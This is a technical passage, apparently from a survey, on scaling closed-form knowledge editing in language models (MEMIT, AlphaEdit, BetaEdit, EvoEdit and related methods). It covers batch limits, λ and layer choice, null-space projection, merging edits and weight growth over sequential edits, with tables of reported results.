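Later tests confirm that large batches can work, but results depend heavily on the model and method. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* tests single batches of 1,000 edits in Llama 3 8B. Its method, JNO, sets the targets of related edits together and avoids giving close keys distant targets.

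| Method | CounterFact: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | ZsRE: efficacy | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.7% | 83.5% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| MEMIT with JNO | 98.6% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| MEMIT with both | 99.4% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Better targets mainly improved generalization, by more than ten points on CounterFact, with little or no loss of specificity. JNO can skip an edit when it finds no working target, which may explain part of its gain. In batches of up to 10,000 edits, the methods without JNO generally got worse faster as the batch grew.

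*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) also reports that performance generally declines with batch size, and that MEMIT disrupts the model least among the editors it compares. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025), for example, AlphaEdit's success on ZsRE fell from 85.1% for a batch of 100 edits to 57.5% for a batch of 500. A method that can make 10,000 edits in GPT-J may therefore not be able to make as many in another model.

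The clearest evidence for solving for all the edits jointly comes from edits in several languages. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 facts in each of 12 languages, for a total of 8,400 edits. They scored each model by its average accuracy on the edits, rephrased questions, unrelated questions and questions that needed one more step of reasoning.

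| How they combined the languages, using MEMIT | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time, in separate models | 63.9% | 67.1% |
| Separate solutions, added together | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate solutions, averaged | 46.2% | 47.8% |
| Solutions that share one covariance, added together | 59.6% | 61.0% |

When the solutions for all 12 languages share a covariance, each one includes every language's keys in the inverse, and their sum is exactly the joint batch write for a layer. Writes solved separately leave out the other languages' keys, so if translations of a fact have similar keys, the model receives nearly the same correction up to 12 times. This would explain why averaging the writes repaired much of the damage. The joint solution held 12 times as many edits as each single-language model and lost only four to six points, which is encouraging for safety rules that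 must hold in many languages.

### Choosing λ and the batch size

A larger λ protects the old outputs but makes the new ones less accurate. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found the best combined score at around 10,000. That scale makes sense for a single edit. In one layer, MEMIT supplies a share s/(s + λ) of the correction, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. Over the keys used to calculate C, the average s is exactly the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. An edit with an average s would therefore receive 52% of its correction at λ = 15,000. Rare names probably have a larger s and receive more. Receiving only part of the correction may explain why Lee and colleagues usually got the best results by multiplying the finished write by slightly more than 1.

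*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) varied λ for batches of 1,024 edits in one layer of Llama 3 8B. The first row is EMMET without the added term. This version requires exact recall.

| λ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 94.1% | 90.1% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 92.6% | 89.8% | 53.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 53.0% |
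| 50,000 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 73.2% |
| 100,000 | 88.0% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| 500,000 | 43.6% | 39.8% | 87.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2% | 31.2% | 87.6% |

A small λ gives nearly the same results as exact recall, as the algebra predicts. Raising λ to 50,000 improved specificity by about 20 points and made the edits work more often. Raising λ can't make the formula fit the stored pairs better, so the gain must come from something the formula doesn't measure. A likely reason is that test prompts produce slightly different keys from the averaged ones, and long writes magnify the differences. Beyond 50,000, the table shows the expected trade-off. The best value here is more than three times MEMIT's setting for GPT-J, so an editor has to repeat the search for each model and layer.

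The best λ also depends on the batch size. The term K₁K₁ᵀ grows with every added edit while λC stays the same, so preservation gets relatively less weight in a larger batch. This may be one reason specificity fell most as Yoon and colleagues increased the batch from 16 to 4,096.

Yoon and colleagues also found that four successive batches of 1,024 edits worked better overall than one batch of 4,096, and concluded that bigger batches are not always better. But the single batch preserved neighboring facts better, which suggests a difference in the effective strength of λ. When an editor splits the edits into batches, each solution penalizes only the newest change to the matrix, not the accumulated change, so four batches are less restricted than one. They tuned λ at a batch size of 1,024, so the experiment doesn't show that four batches would still work better if each batch size had its own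 λ.

Raising λ does not fully solve the problems of long editing sequences either. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) ran 2,000 sequential edits with λ doubled from 15,000 to 30,000. The weights changed somewhat less, but the edits also worked less well.

### Choosing the layers

Meng and colleagues chose MEMIT's layers by causal tracing, which disrupts the model's processing of a subject and then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones recover the answer. In GPT-J, spreading the edits over more of the middle layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late feed-forward layers or attention worked considerably worse. This fits their account of recall, in which the middle layers add facts to the subject's last token and attention then carries them to the end of the prompt. An edit to a late layer may change the subject's token only after attention has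 carried the facts onward.

Causal tracing doesn't always find the best layer. Yoon and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama 3 8B and got the best results at layer 1, counting from zero. They got a similar result for Llama-2 7B, although earlier work had recommended layer 5. Li and colleagues found that layers 4 and 8 were the best pair for BLUE in Llama 3 8B. They tested 30 successive batches of 100 edits, so the best layers may depend on the number of edits as well as the method.

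The number of layers matters more as the batch grows. Gupta and colleagues found that one layer was enough for small batches, while several layers gave better results for large ones in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not in Llama-2 7B. Results in Llama 3 8B also suggest that several layers work better for large batches. With 1,000 edits across five layers, specificity was 89.2%, almost the same as the 89.5% that Li and colleagues report for the unedited model. With 1,024 edits in one layer, it was only 73.2% at the λ that Yoon and colleagues chose. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also used different layers and test facts.

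In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern by depth. They wrote ZsRE facts into one third of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers at a time, training the same number of parameters in each third.

| Layers | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
| 9 to 16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
| 17 to 24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

Deeper writes were easier to recall but interfered more with other facts. The middle third gave the best balance, because moving to the last third gained less than four points of recall and lost 18 points of specificity. The interference in the last third occurred even though the training directly protected against it by including the prompts used to measure specificity.

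Shi and colleagues made these edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, rather than with a closed-form solution. They applied it to the attention blocks, making the edits one after another in runs of up to 512 and scoring each one immediately. This method can change what happens at every token, including the last one, which may be why late layers recalled facts well here but not in MEMIT. The result is a good reason to test specificity separately at each depth, but it doesn't identify the best layers for writing a batch of edits at once.

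### How much room a successful batch demonstrates

GPT-J's limit for storing exact values is 16,384 pairs, and MEMIT's 10,000 edits filled 61% of it. Nearly all the edits worked, which shows that the keys of thousands of different subjects are distinct enough to use much of this capacity. If a matrix of this shape only had to rank the right answer first, it could hold about 2.3 million pairs by the estimate for random keys, and 10,000 edits are less than 1% of that. Meng and colleagues stopped at 10,000, so they did not find the point at which the layers fail.

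Tests on a single layer reach a limit much earlier. Gupta and colleagues tried batches of 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 10,000 edits, and judged the following to be the largest batches that succeeded.

| Model | Entries in a key | Largest successful batch | Share of the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,024 | 16% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11,008 | 256 | 2% |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 4,096 | 25% |

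Key length doesn't determine the practical limit, since Llama-2 7B has longer keys than GPT-2 XL but held a quarter as many edits. This may be partly because Gupta and colleagues edited Llama-2's layer 5, which later turned out to be a poor choice. They also took λ from earlier work, so better settings might raise all three figures. For an untested model, a few hundred edits in one layer is a safer first estimate than 10,000.

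Edits with high scores can also do damage that the scores don't measure. CounterFact's specificity test covers facts about other subjects, but an edit can change other facts about the same subject. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* finds that after MEMIT edits to GPT-J, an average of 66% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong on RippleEdits, a test of related facts. Editing can also harm general abilities. Gupta and colleagues saw losses on language tasks after batches of only 256 edits in Llama-2 7B.

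Safety edits differ most from the 10,000 fact edits in their targets. The facts had many different answers, so their side effects could partly cancel, but the side effects of thousands of refusals would tend to add up. Before relying on a batch of refusals, an editor should therefore write batches of increasing size and check how often the model refuses harmless requests at each size.

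## Adding edits over time without overwriting earlier ones

A batch write protects its edits from one another because all their keys enter the same inverse. Adding edits later requires a new solution, which protects only the keys it includes. The preserved keys come from ordinary text, so they don't include the keys of earlier edits. The new write can overwrite those edits, as the write for B nearly erased A in the two-key example.

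### Keeping a record of past keys

The simplest remedy is to add the earlier edits' keys to the preserved set. The editor keeps a running sum, S, of the products KKᵀ from all earlier writes. The history-aware version of MEMIT's write is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + S + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

After each write, the editor adds K₁K₁ᵀ to S. S stays the same size however many edits it covers. For GPT-J, it takes about 1.1 GB per edited layer at 32-bit precision.

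In the two-key example, storing 1 for A gives the matrix (1, 0). If A's key is in S and λ is close to zero, the write for B becomes (0, −2), and the result is (1, −2), the same as the batch solution. This match holds in general as long as the keys and target values stay fixed. In a real model both change, because edits to a lower layer alter the keys in the layers above it, and the editor computes each new target on a model that earlier edits have changed.

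In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this record by making edits one at a time in Llama 3 8B. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one.

| Where the key comes from | Edits | Efficacy without history | Efficacy with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | 300 | 79.7% | 96.8% |
| Last token of the subject | 2,000 | 0% | 95.6% |
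| Last token of the prompt | 300 | 26.3% | 54.7% |
| Last token of the prompt | 2,000 | 0% | 0% |

Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so keys taken from the last token overlap heavily. A record of past keys can't separate edits whose keys are nearly identical. This is a concern for safety edits because the privacy edits of Ruzzetti and colleagues also used the prompt's last token. Their prompts were long passages, though, which may have kept the keys further apart.

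The record also protected general abilities. After 2,000 edits keyed to subjects, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 59.8 with the record and 10.0 without it. To explain this, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem that the total change to the weights is smaller with the record than without it, provided that the individual changes don't conflict, meaning that no two of them have a negative dot product when treated as vectors.

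The two-key example shows why the condition matters. If both targets are 1, the changes don't conflict, and the total change has length 1.12 with history and 1.28 without. If the targets are 1 and −1, the plain writes conflict, and the total change has length 2.24 with history but still 1.28 without, because the second plain write partly cancels the first. The theorem therefore applies better to a list of refusals than to a list in which similar prompts need opposite answers.

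The record has to contain the keys from the actual past edits. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with keys from randomly chosen edits, the weights changed less than with no record, but the edits worked less well than with the true record.

### Projecting edits into a null space

A penalty on changes to preserved outputs makes those changes small, but not zero. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out to make them exactly zero by allowing edits only in directions that no preserved key uses. With the preserved keys as the columns of K₀, the construction has three steps:

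1. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. For such a vector x, xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = |K₀ᵀx|² = 0, so x is orthogonal to every preserved key. These vectors span the null space.
2. Place them in the columns of a matrix U and form P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part of it that lies in the null space, so PK₀ = 0.
3. Use ΔP as the change to the weights, in place of Δ. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, whatever Δ is.

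The preserved outputs can no longer change, so the editor drops the penalty that protected them. What remains is the error on the new edits, a penalty for disturbing earlier edits and a penalty, with weight μ, on the size of the change. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(SP + K₁K₁ᵀP + μI)⁻¹

P depends only on the preserved keys, so the editor computes it once. If A = (1, 0) is the only preserved key, P keeps only the second entry of each key. With μ close to zero, the write that raises the output for B by 1 is then (0, 1.25), the same as in the earlier joint solution.

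Fang and colleagues took 100,000 preserved keys from Wikipedia and made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact, efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tests stayed close to the original model's even after 3,000 edits. Specificity, however, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so preserving a sample of Wikipedia keys evidently doesn't protect every fact near an edited one.

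The comparison may also overstate the projection's benefit. Fang and colleagues give a formula for MEMIT that includes past keys, but MEMIT's 65.7% efficacy after 2,000 edits looks more like the result of a version without them. When Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT with past keys in the same model, efficacy was still 87.1% after 5,000 single edits, under a stricter rule for success.

### Why preserved outputs still change

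The guarantee requires a null space, and real layers normally don't have one. Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full rank, with no zero eigenvalues, so an exact P would be the zero matrix and would block every edit. AlphaEdit instead treats eigenvalues below a cutoff as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, while later papers that follow the released code use 0.02.

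The directions below the cutoff still carry some of the preserved keys, and edits along them change the preserved outputs. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. Suppose the editor takes the eigenvalues from the average, C, and uses a cutoff of ε. The average squared change in the preserved outputs is then at most

ε‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the total change from all the edits so far. With ε = 0.02, the typical shift in an output can be up to 0.14 times the length of Δ. The limit grows as edits accumulate, and it grows fastest when their changes point the same way.

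Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing, with or without history, and often exceeded MEMIT's. This may be because AlphaEdit blocks changes along the busiest directions completely but protects moderately busy ones less than MEMIT does. For example, along a direction with an eigenvalue just below 0.02, MEMIT with λ = 15,000 applies a penalty of nearly 300, while AlphaEdit applies only μ, which is 10 in their tests.

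The cutoff also blocks very few directions. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined P in Llama 3 8B, where keys have 14,336 entries, and found only a few dozen eigenvalues above the cutoff. P was therefore almost the identity matrix, and removing it from AlphaEdit made little difference to efficacy, generalization or specificity over most of the range of μ. Changing μ had a far larger effect, and performance collapsed when μ was very small.

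They also ran a version with the history term and a uniform penalty on the size of the change, but no projection. After 1,000 edits, its efficacy was 99.9% and its specificity 72.2%, compared with 99.8% and 73.3% for AlphaEdit. Lowering the cutoff so that P blocked more directions raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, because the new edits required some of the blocked directions. At these settings, most of AlphaEdit's stability seems to come from the history term and the size penalty.

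Yang and colleagues propose replacing the uniform penalty with one that is stronger for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. This raised specificity to 75.7%.

### Closing off directions that earlier edits use

AlphaEdit's projection P protects only the original preserved keys, so the method relies on a penalty alone to protect past edits. Two later methods also remove the directions of past edits from P.

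BetaEdit also restores the penalty on preserved outputs, to limit the leakage. Its write is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP((λC + S + K₁K₁ᵀ)P + μI)⁻¹

where P now keeps only the directions in which λC + S has eigenvalues below the cutoff. Recomputing P is expensive, so Liu and colleagues do it once every 1,000 edits. They tested the method with one edit per write, again counting only the model's most probable answer. The table gives efficacy, and all three methods in it use history.

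| Model and dataset | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | MEMIT | 98.5% | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 86.0% | 84.2% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
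| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |

BetaEdit has little advantage at 300 edits, but at 10,000 it is the only one of the three methods that still works in every row. Even with BetaEdit, specificity on CounterFact fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, and from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3-4B. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell only from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000, so a general test alone would not have shown most of this loss.

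Both changes to AlphaEdit seem necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed either the leakage penalty or the projection away from past edits, efficacy on CounterFact in Llama 3 8B was zero after 5,000 edits. The result for the projection is puzzling, because BetaEdit without it is almost the same as history-aware MEMIT, which reached 87.1%. A difference in λ may explain the gap, because values of 0 or 10 also led to collapse, while 10,000 restricted the edits too much. When the researchers added the projection to MEMIT and two related methods, all three remained effective through 10,000 edits.

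In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) shrink P after every write. They multiply the new keys by P, find the main directions of the result, and subtract those directions from P, which takes less computation than rebuilding P. They prove that without a cutoff, P would block exactly the span of all the preserved and edited keys. But if the preserved keys had full rank, that P would be zero from the start, so EvoEdit depends on a cutoff, as AlphaEdit does. A second theorem bounds the resulting error.

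Null-space drift is the size of PKₚ, where P is the projection applied to new edits and the columns of Kₚ are the keys of all past edits. It measures how much of the past keys lies in directions that new edits can still use. Over 10,000 edits, it grew by orders of magnitude more in AlphaEdit than in EvoEdit. Some growth is unavoidable with a fixed P that is close to the identity, since every edit adds another key to Kₚ. The drift therefore shows that AlphaEdit's projection doesn't protect earlier edits, but it doesn't show how much those edits have degraded.

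A more direct test tracked the first 100 of 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B. After all 2,000, AlphaEdit's accuracy on those first edits had fallen by 53% on the original prompts and 34% on rephrased ones, while EvoEdit's had fallen by 2% and 7%. The oldest safety edits matter as much as the newest, so anyone editing a model should score old and new edits separately instead of relying on an average. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, efficacy on CounterFact was 98.3% for EvoEdit and 66.8% for AlphaEdit, although EvoEdit's specificity was only 63.9%.

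*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) uses the null space of the model's own weights rather than storing past keys, and it chooses which layer to change for each edit.

### Reproducing AlphaEdit and extending it to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published code on the three original models and five newer ones. With 2,000 edits in batches of 100, they came within about two percentage points of the original paper's efficacy and specificity. In Llama 3 8B, for example, efficacy was 99.3% and specificity was 69.0%.

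They could not reproduce the quality of the generated text. Part of the problem was a function that mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing it improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity compare the probabilities of given answers, so they don't measure whether the generated text is coherent. It is unclear whether the edits or the remaining code caused the incoherence.

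Results on the newer models were uneven.

| Model, after 2,000 edits | CounterFact: efficacy | Specificity | ZsRE: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 80.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 66.5% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3% | 55.2% | 0.4% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3 fails because it combines several weight matrices that the code is written to handle separately. But even before editing, Phi-3 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 46.4% of CounterFact prompts, compared with 7.8% for Llama 3 8B. That points to a fault in how the code runs or scores the model, so the result is weak evidence about null-space projection. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the hidden state, which could prevent an edit from having its intended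 effect. The guarantee for preserved keys would still hold, because rescaling an unchanged output gives the same result as before.

The researchers then continued to 10,000 edits in four models, testing general abilities after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, as in the original paper, and the main losses appeared after about 5,000. In Llama 3 8B, the score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, dropping sharply from about 5,000 edits. On HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible ending for a passage, it declined gradually to the level of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Those two older models changed less, but they started with low scores on several tests.

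The refusal results matter most for safety. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama 3 8B began with the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the others' level. The edits were ordinary factual ones unrelated to refusal, yet they damaged a safety behavior. It is unclear from the single score whether the model had started to answer unsafe requests or refuse harmless ones. The other three models' scores stayed nearly constant after any initial drop, but a model that treats every request alike could also have a constant score.

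### Counting the directions that remain

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the decline near 5,000 edits might mean the null space had filled up. A dimension count can test this. The number of free directions is the rank of P minus the number of independent directions that past edits use. In Llama 3 8B, the rank of AlphaEdit's P is roughly 14,300 (14,336 minus a few dozen). If every edit uses a new direction, about 9,300 directions are free after 5,000 edits and about 4,300 after 10,000.

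Yang and colleagues measured P only in Llama 3 8B, so the table uses the full key length as an upper limit for all four models. The efficacy figures are from the reproduction on CounterFact.

| Model | Entries in a key | Share used by 5,000 edits | Efficacy at 2,000 | At 5,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 78% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 61% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
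| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 35% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 31% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All four models had the same efficacy at 5,000 edits. If they had run out of room, GPT-2 XL should have failed long before GPT-J. A layer that is 35% full should also still work well, because with random keys, a new edit that avoids all the old ones would need a weight change only about 24% larger than in an empty layer.

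The scores at 5,000 edits are also suspicious. Efficacy and specificity add up to nearly 100% in three of the models and 95% in the fourth, and a sum near 100% was also the sign of collapse in the long run of MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B. If it means the same here, GPT-J had collapsed completely at 5,000 edits and recovered by 10,000. The standard errors suggest that each score covers all the edits made so far. An efficacy of 97.8% over 10,000 edits would then mean that at least 95% of the first 5,000 worked at that point, though only 48% of them had worked at 5,000. Edits to other facts contain no information that could restore the lost ones, so at least one of the two scores is probably an error. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery was real.

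Other experiments confirm that there was room. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) used AlphaEdit to write 5,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-2 XL in a single round, with 97.1% efficacy. EvoEdit's 98.3% after 10,000 edits in Llama 3 8B came from a layer with up to 70% of its directions in use. BetaEdit made 78.5% of 10,000 edits work in Qwen3-4B, whose keys have only 9,728 entries.

The dimension count therefore doesn't predict when AlphaEdit fails, which seems to depend more on the damage that accumulates from repeated writes.

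### Why papers disagree about the limit

Reported limits for AlphaEdit range from fewer than 5,000 edits to more than 10,000. Even on Llama 3 8B alone, the reported limit depends on how the researchers made and scored the edits.

| Source | Dataset | Edits per write | Rule for success | Total edits | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | CounterFact | 100 | New answer beats old | 2,000 | 98.9% |
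| Suresh and Hariharan | CounterFact | 100 | New answer beats old | 5,000 | 49.0% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | CounterFact | 100 | New answer beats old | 10,000 | 69.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues | CounterFact | 100 | New answer beats old | 10,000 | 66.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | CounterFact | 1 | New answer ranks first | 5,000 | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | ZsRE | 1 | New answer ranks first | 5,000 | 84.2% |
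| Liu and colleagues | ZsRE | 1 | New answer ranks first | 10,000 | 0% |

Some of the gap comes from using different rules for success. The looser rule can hide a collapse, so scores of 49.0% and 0% at 5,000 edits could come from equally broken models. The two scores at 10,000 edits, 66.8% and 69.4%, are close and indicate severe damage.

Batch size matters because 5,000 edits take 50 writes in batches of 100 but 5,000 writes when made one at a time. Each write changes the model that the editor uses to compute the next keys and targets, while the record of past keys still contains keys computed before the change. Making edits one at a time gives these mismatches more chances to build up.

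How much each edit has to change the model depends on the dataset. Before editing, Llama 3 8B already produced the requested answer for about 37% of the ZsRE prompts, but for only 0.3% of the CounterFact prompts. ZsRE edits therefore probably need smaller corrections, and the layer can take more of them before it fails. Safety edits that turn a fluent harmful answer into a refusal may be closer to CounterFact edits in this respect.

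### Merging edits made by separate parties

Several organizations may also edit their own copies of the same model. Hospitals, for example, might each correct clinical facts but be unable to share their lists of edits. Sugawara and Okada studied how to combine such edits when each party uses AlphaEdit with the same P.

Simple methods failed in an experiment that divided 5,000 CounterFact edits among ten parties editing GPT-2 XL and compared the results with a joint solution for all the edits.

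| Method | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Joint solution | 97.1% | 64.4% |
| Average of the ten changes | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| Sum of the ten changes | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Weighted merge designed for MEMIT | 79.7% | 60.2% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% |

Averaging gives each edit only a tenth of its correction, and a plain sum fails as it did for the separate solutions in 12 languages. The weighted merge comes from the earlier method CollabEdit, which multiplies each party's change by a matrix computed from the parties' keys. With MEMIT, this multiplication cancels the inverse in each separate solution and replaces it with the joint one. AlphaEdit uses a different inverse, so the terms do not cancel.

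The weighted merge also breaks AlphaEdit's protection of preserved keys. Each party's change ends in P, which sends the preserved keys K₀ to zero. The merge multiplies that change on the right by a weight matrix M, so P acts on MK₀ instead of K₀ and may not send all of it to zero. About 14% of the merged change, measured by length, lay outside the directions that P allows. With the total number of edits fixed, efficacy fell from 93.8% with two parties to 87.3% with five and 79.7% with ten.

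FedAlphaEdit uses weights that match AlphaEdit's formula. Party i sends its change, Δᵢ, together with PAᵢP, where Aᵢ is the sum of its key products. The coordinator computes

Δ = [Σ Δᵢ(PAᵢP + μI)] (Σ PAᵢP + μI)⁻¹

Each term in the square brackets removes one party's own inverse, and the last factor applies the joint inverse once. Sugawara and Okada prove that the result equals the joint AlphaEdit solution if all parties compute their keys from the same model state. Editing several layers breaks that condition, because each party's changes to the lower layers alter its keys in the higher ones. When they edited only one layer, efficacy came within 0.1 points of the joint solution, which supports this explanation for the remaining 2.4-point gap.

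Sharing PAᵢP doesn't fully hide the edits. If a party has only a few edits, the coordinator can recover their projected keys from this matrix, except for the sign. That could be a serious weakness for privacy edits, whose keys may identify the people the edits are meant to protect. The experiments covered two models of about 1.5 billion parameters and did not test cases where parties want conflicting answers.

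## Keeping the weights from growing as edits accumulate

Sequential editing can ruin a model long before its layers reach capacity. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B one fact at a time. The model collapsed after about 400 edits, less than 3% of the 14,336 pairs that one of its matrices could return exactly. Crosstalk between the edits explains some of the damage, but the weights also grow as edits accumulate, and this growth leads to further growth.

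### Gradual and catastrophic forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, described this failure in two phases. They drew four sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and wrote each set into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and neighboring facts, and its scores on language tasks fell. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost almost all its earlier edits and could no longer do the language tasks. New edits also began to fail.

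The distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values also rose slowly, then jumped at the moment of collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a network's layers depend on one another's signals because they were trained together, so a layer that moves too far from its original weights produces output that later layers can't use.

In ROME, accumulation was only part of the cause. When the researchers applied the edit that had broken a model to an untouched copy, it broke that copy too. On average, these "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEMIT, GPT-J took about 1,400 single edits before the catastrophic phase began, and the edit that finally broke it did not break it when made first. Something about the state left by the earlier edits must have made that edit dangerous.

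### How each write changes the size of the matrix

Liu and colleagues trace the danger to the length of the values. Let ‖W‖² again be the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A plain write for the key k gives

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + δkᵀ / |k|², with δ = v_new − v_old

where v_old = Wₙ₋₁k is the output before the edit. The new size follows in two steps:

1. Expanding the square gives ‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (|δ|² + 2 δ·v_old) / |k|².
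2. Since v_new = v_old + δ, the term in brackets equals |v_new|² − |v_old|².

The result is an exact recursion:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

A plain write replaces only the part of the matrix along the direction of k, so the matrix grows only if the new value is longer than the old one. In the earlier two-key example, the matrix (1, 0) gave 0.6 for B before the editor wrote −1. The recursion gives a new squared size of 1 + 1 − 0.36 = 1.64, which matches the squared size of the resulting matrix, (0.04, −1.28).

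The same recursion holds for ROME's write after whitening, but the quantity that grows is ‖WC^½‖², the average squared length of the layer's output on ordinary text.

### Why the growth feeds on itself

The recursion by itself doesn't force the weights to grow, since edits with short values would shrink them. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the values at checkpoints during long runs. The squared lengths of both old and new values rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², apart from a constant, and the new values rose faster. The lengths of the keys barely changed. If s_new and s_old are the two slopes, the expected size after n edits is approximately

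‖Wₙ‖² ≈ Rⁿ ‖W₀‖² + α(Rⁿ − 1), with R = 1 + (s_new − s_old) / |k|²

where α depends on the constants in the two fits. Because s_new is larger than s_old, R is above 1 and the growth is exponential.

New values probably get longer because the search for each one starts from the layer's current output. If that output is already large, changing the model's answer takes a larger correction. MEMIT's cap on the correction doesn't prevent this, because the cap is a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, and the hidden state grows too.

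For example, suppose every key has length 1 and W starts with length 10. At each edit, the new value's squared length is 5% of the current ‖W‖² and the old value's is 3%, so the edit adds 2% to ‖W‖². In the last column of the table, the editor instead keeps every new value at the length of the first one, 2.24.

| Edits | Length of W | Length of the next new value | Length of W with new values fixed at 2.24 |
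|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.24 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 26.9 | 6.02 | 12.8 |
| 200 | 72.4 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| 400 | 525 | 117 | 12.9 |

The first edit adds only 1% to the length of W, but by the 400th, the writes are about 50 times as large as at the start. With fixed values, W stops growing once the old outputs are as long as the new values. If W became any larger, the next write would replace a longer value with a shorter one and shrink W.

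In MEMIT runs on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the weights' size rose almost in a straight line, as exponential growth predicts. The exponential law is a fit to measured slopes, so it could fail for another editor or outside the measured range. It can be consistent with the proof in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that the weights grow at most linearly when an editor ignores past edits, because that proof assumes a fixed upper limit on the length of the keys and corrections. The paper notes that these can grow with the weights near collapse, so linear growth is the worst case only while this feedback is weak.

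### Rescaling each value to a fixed length

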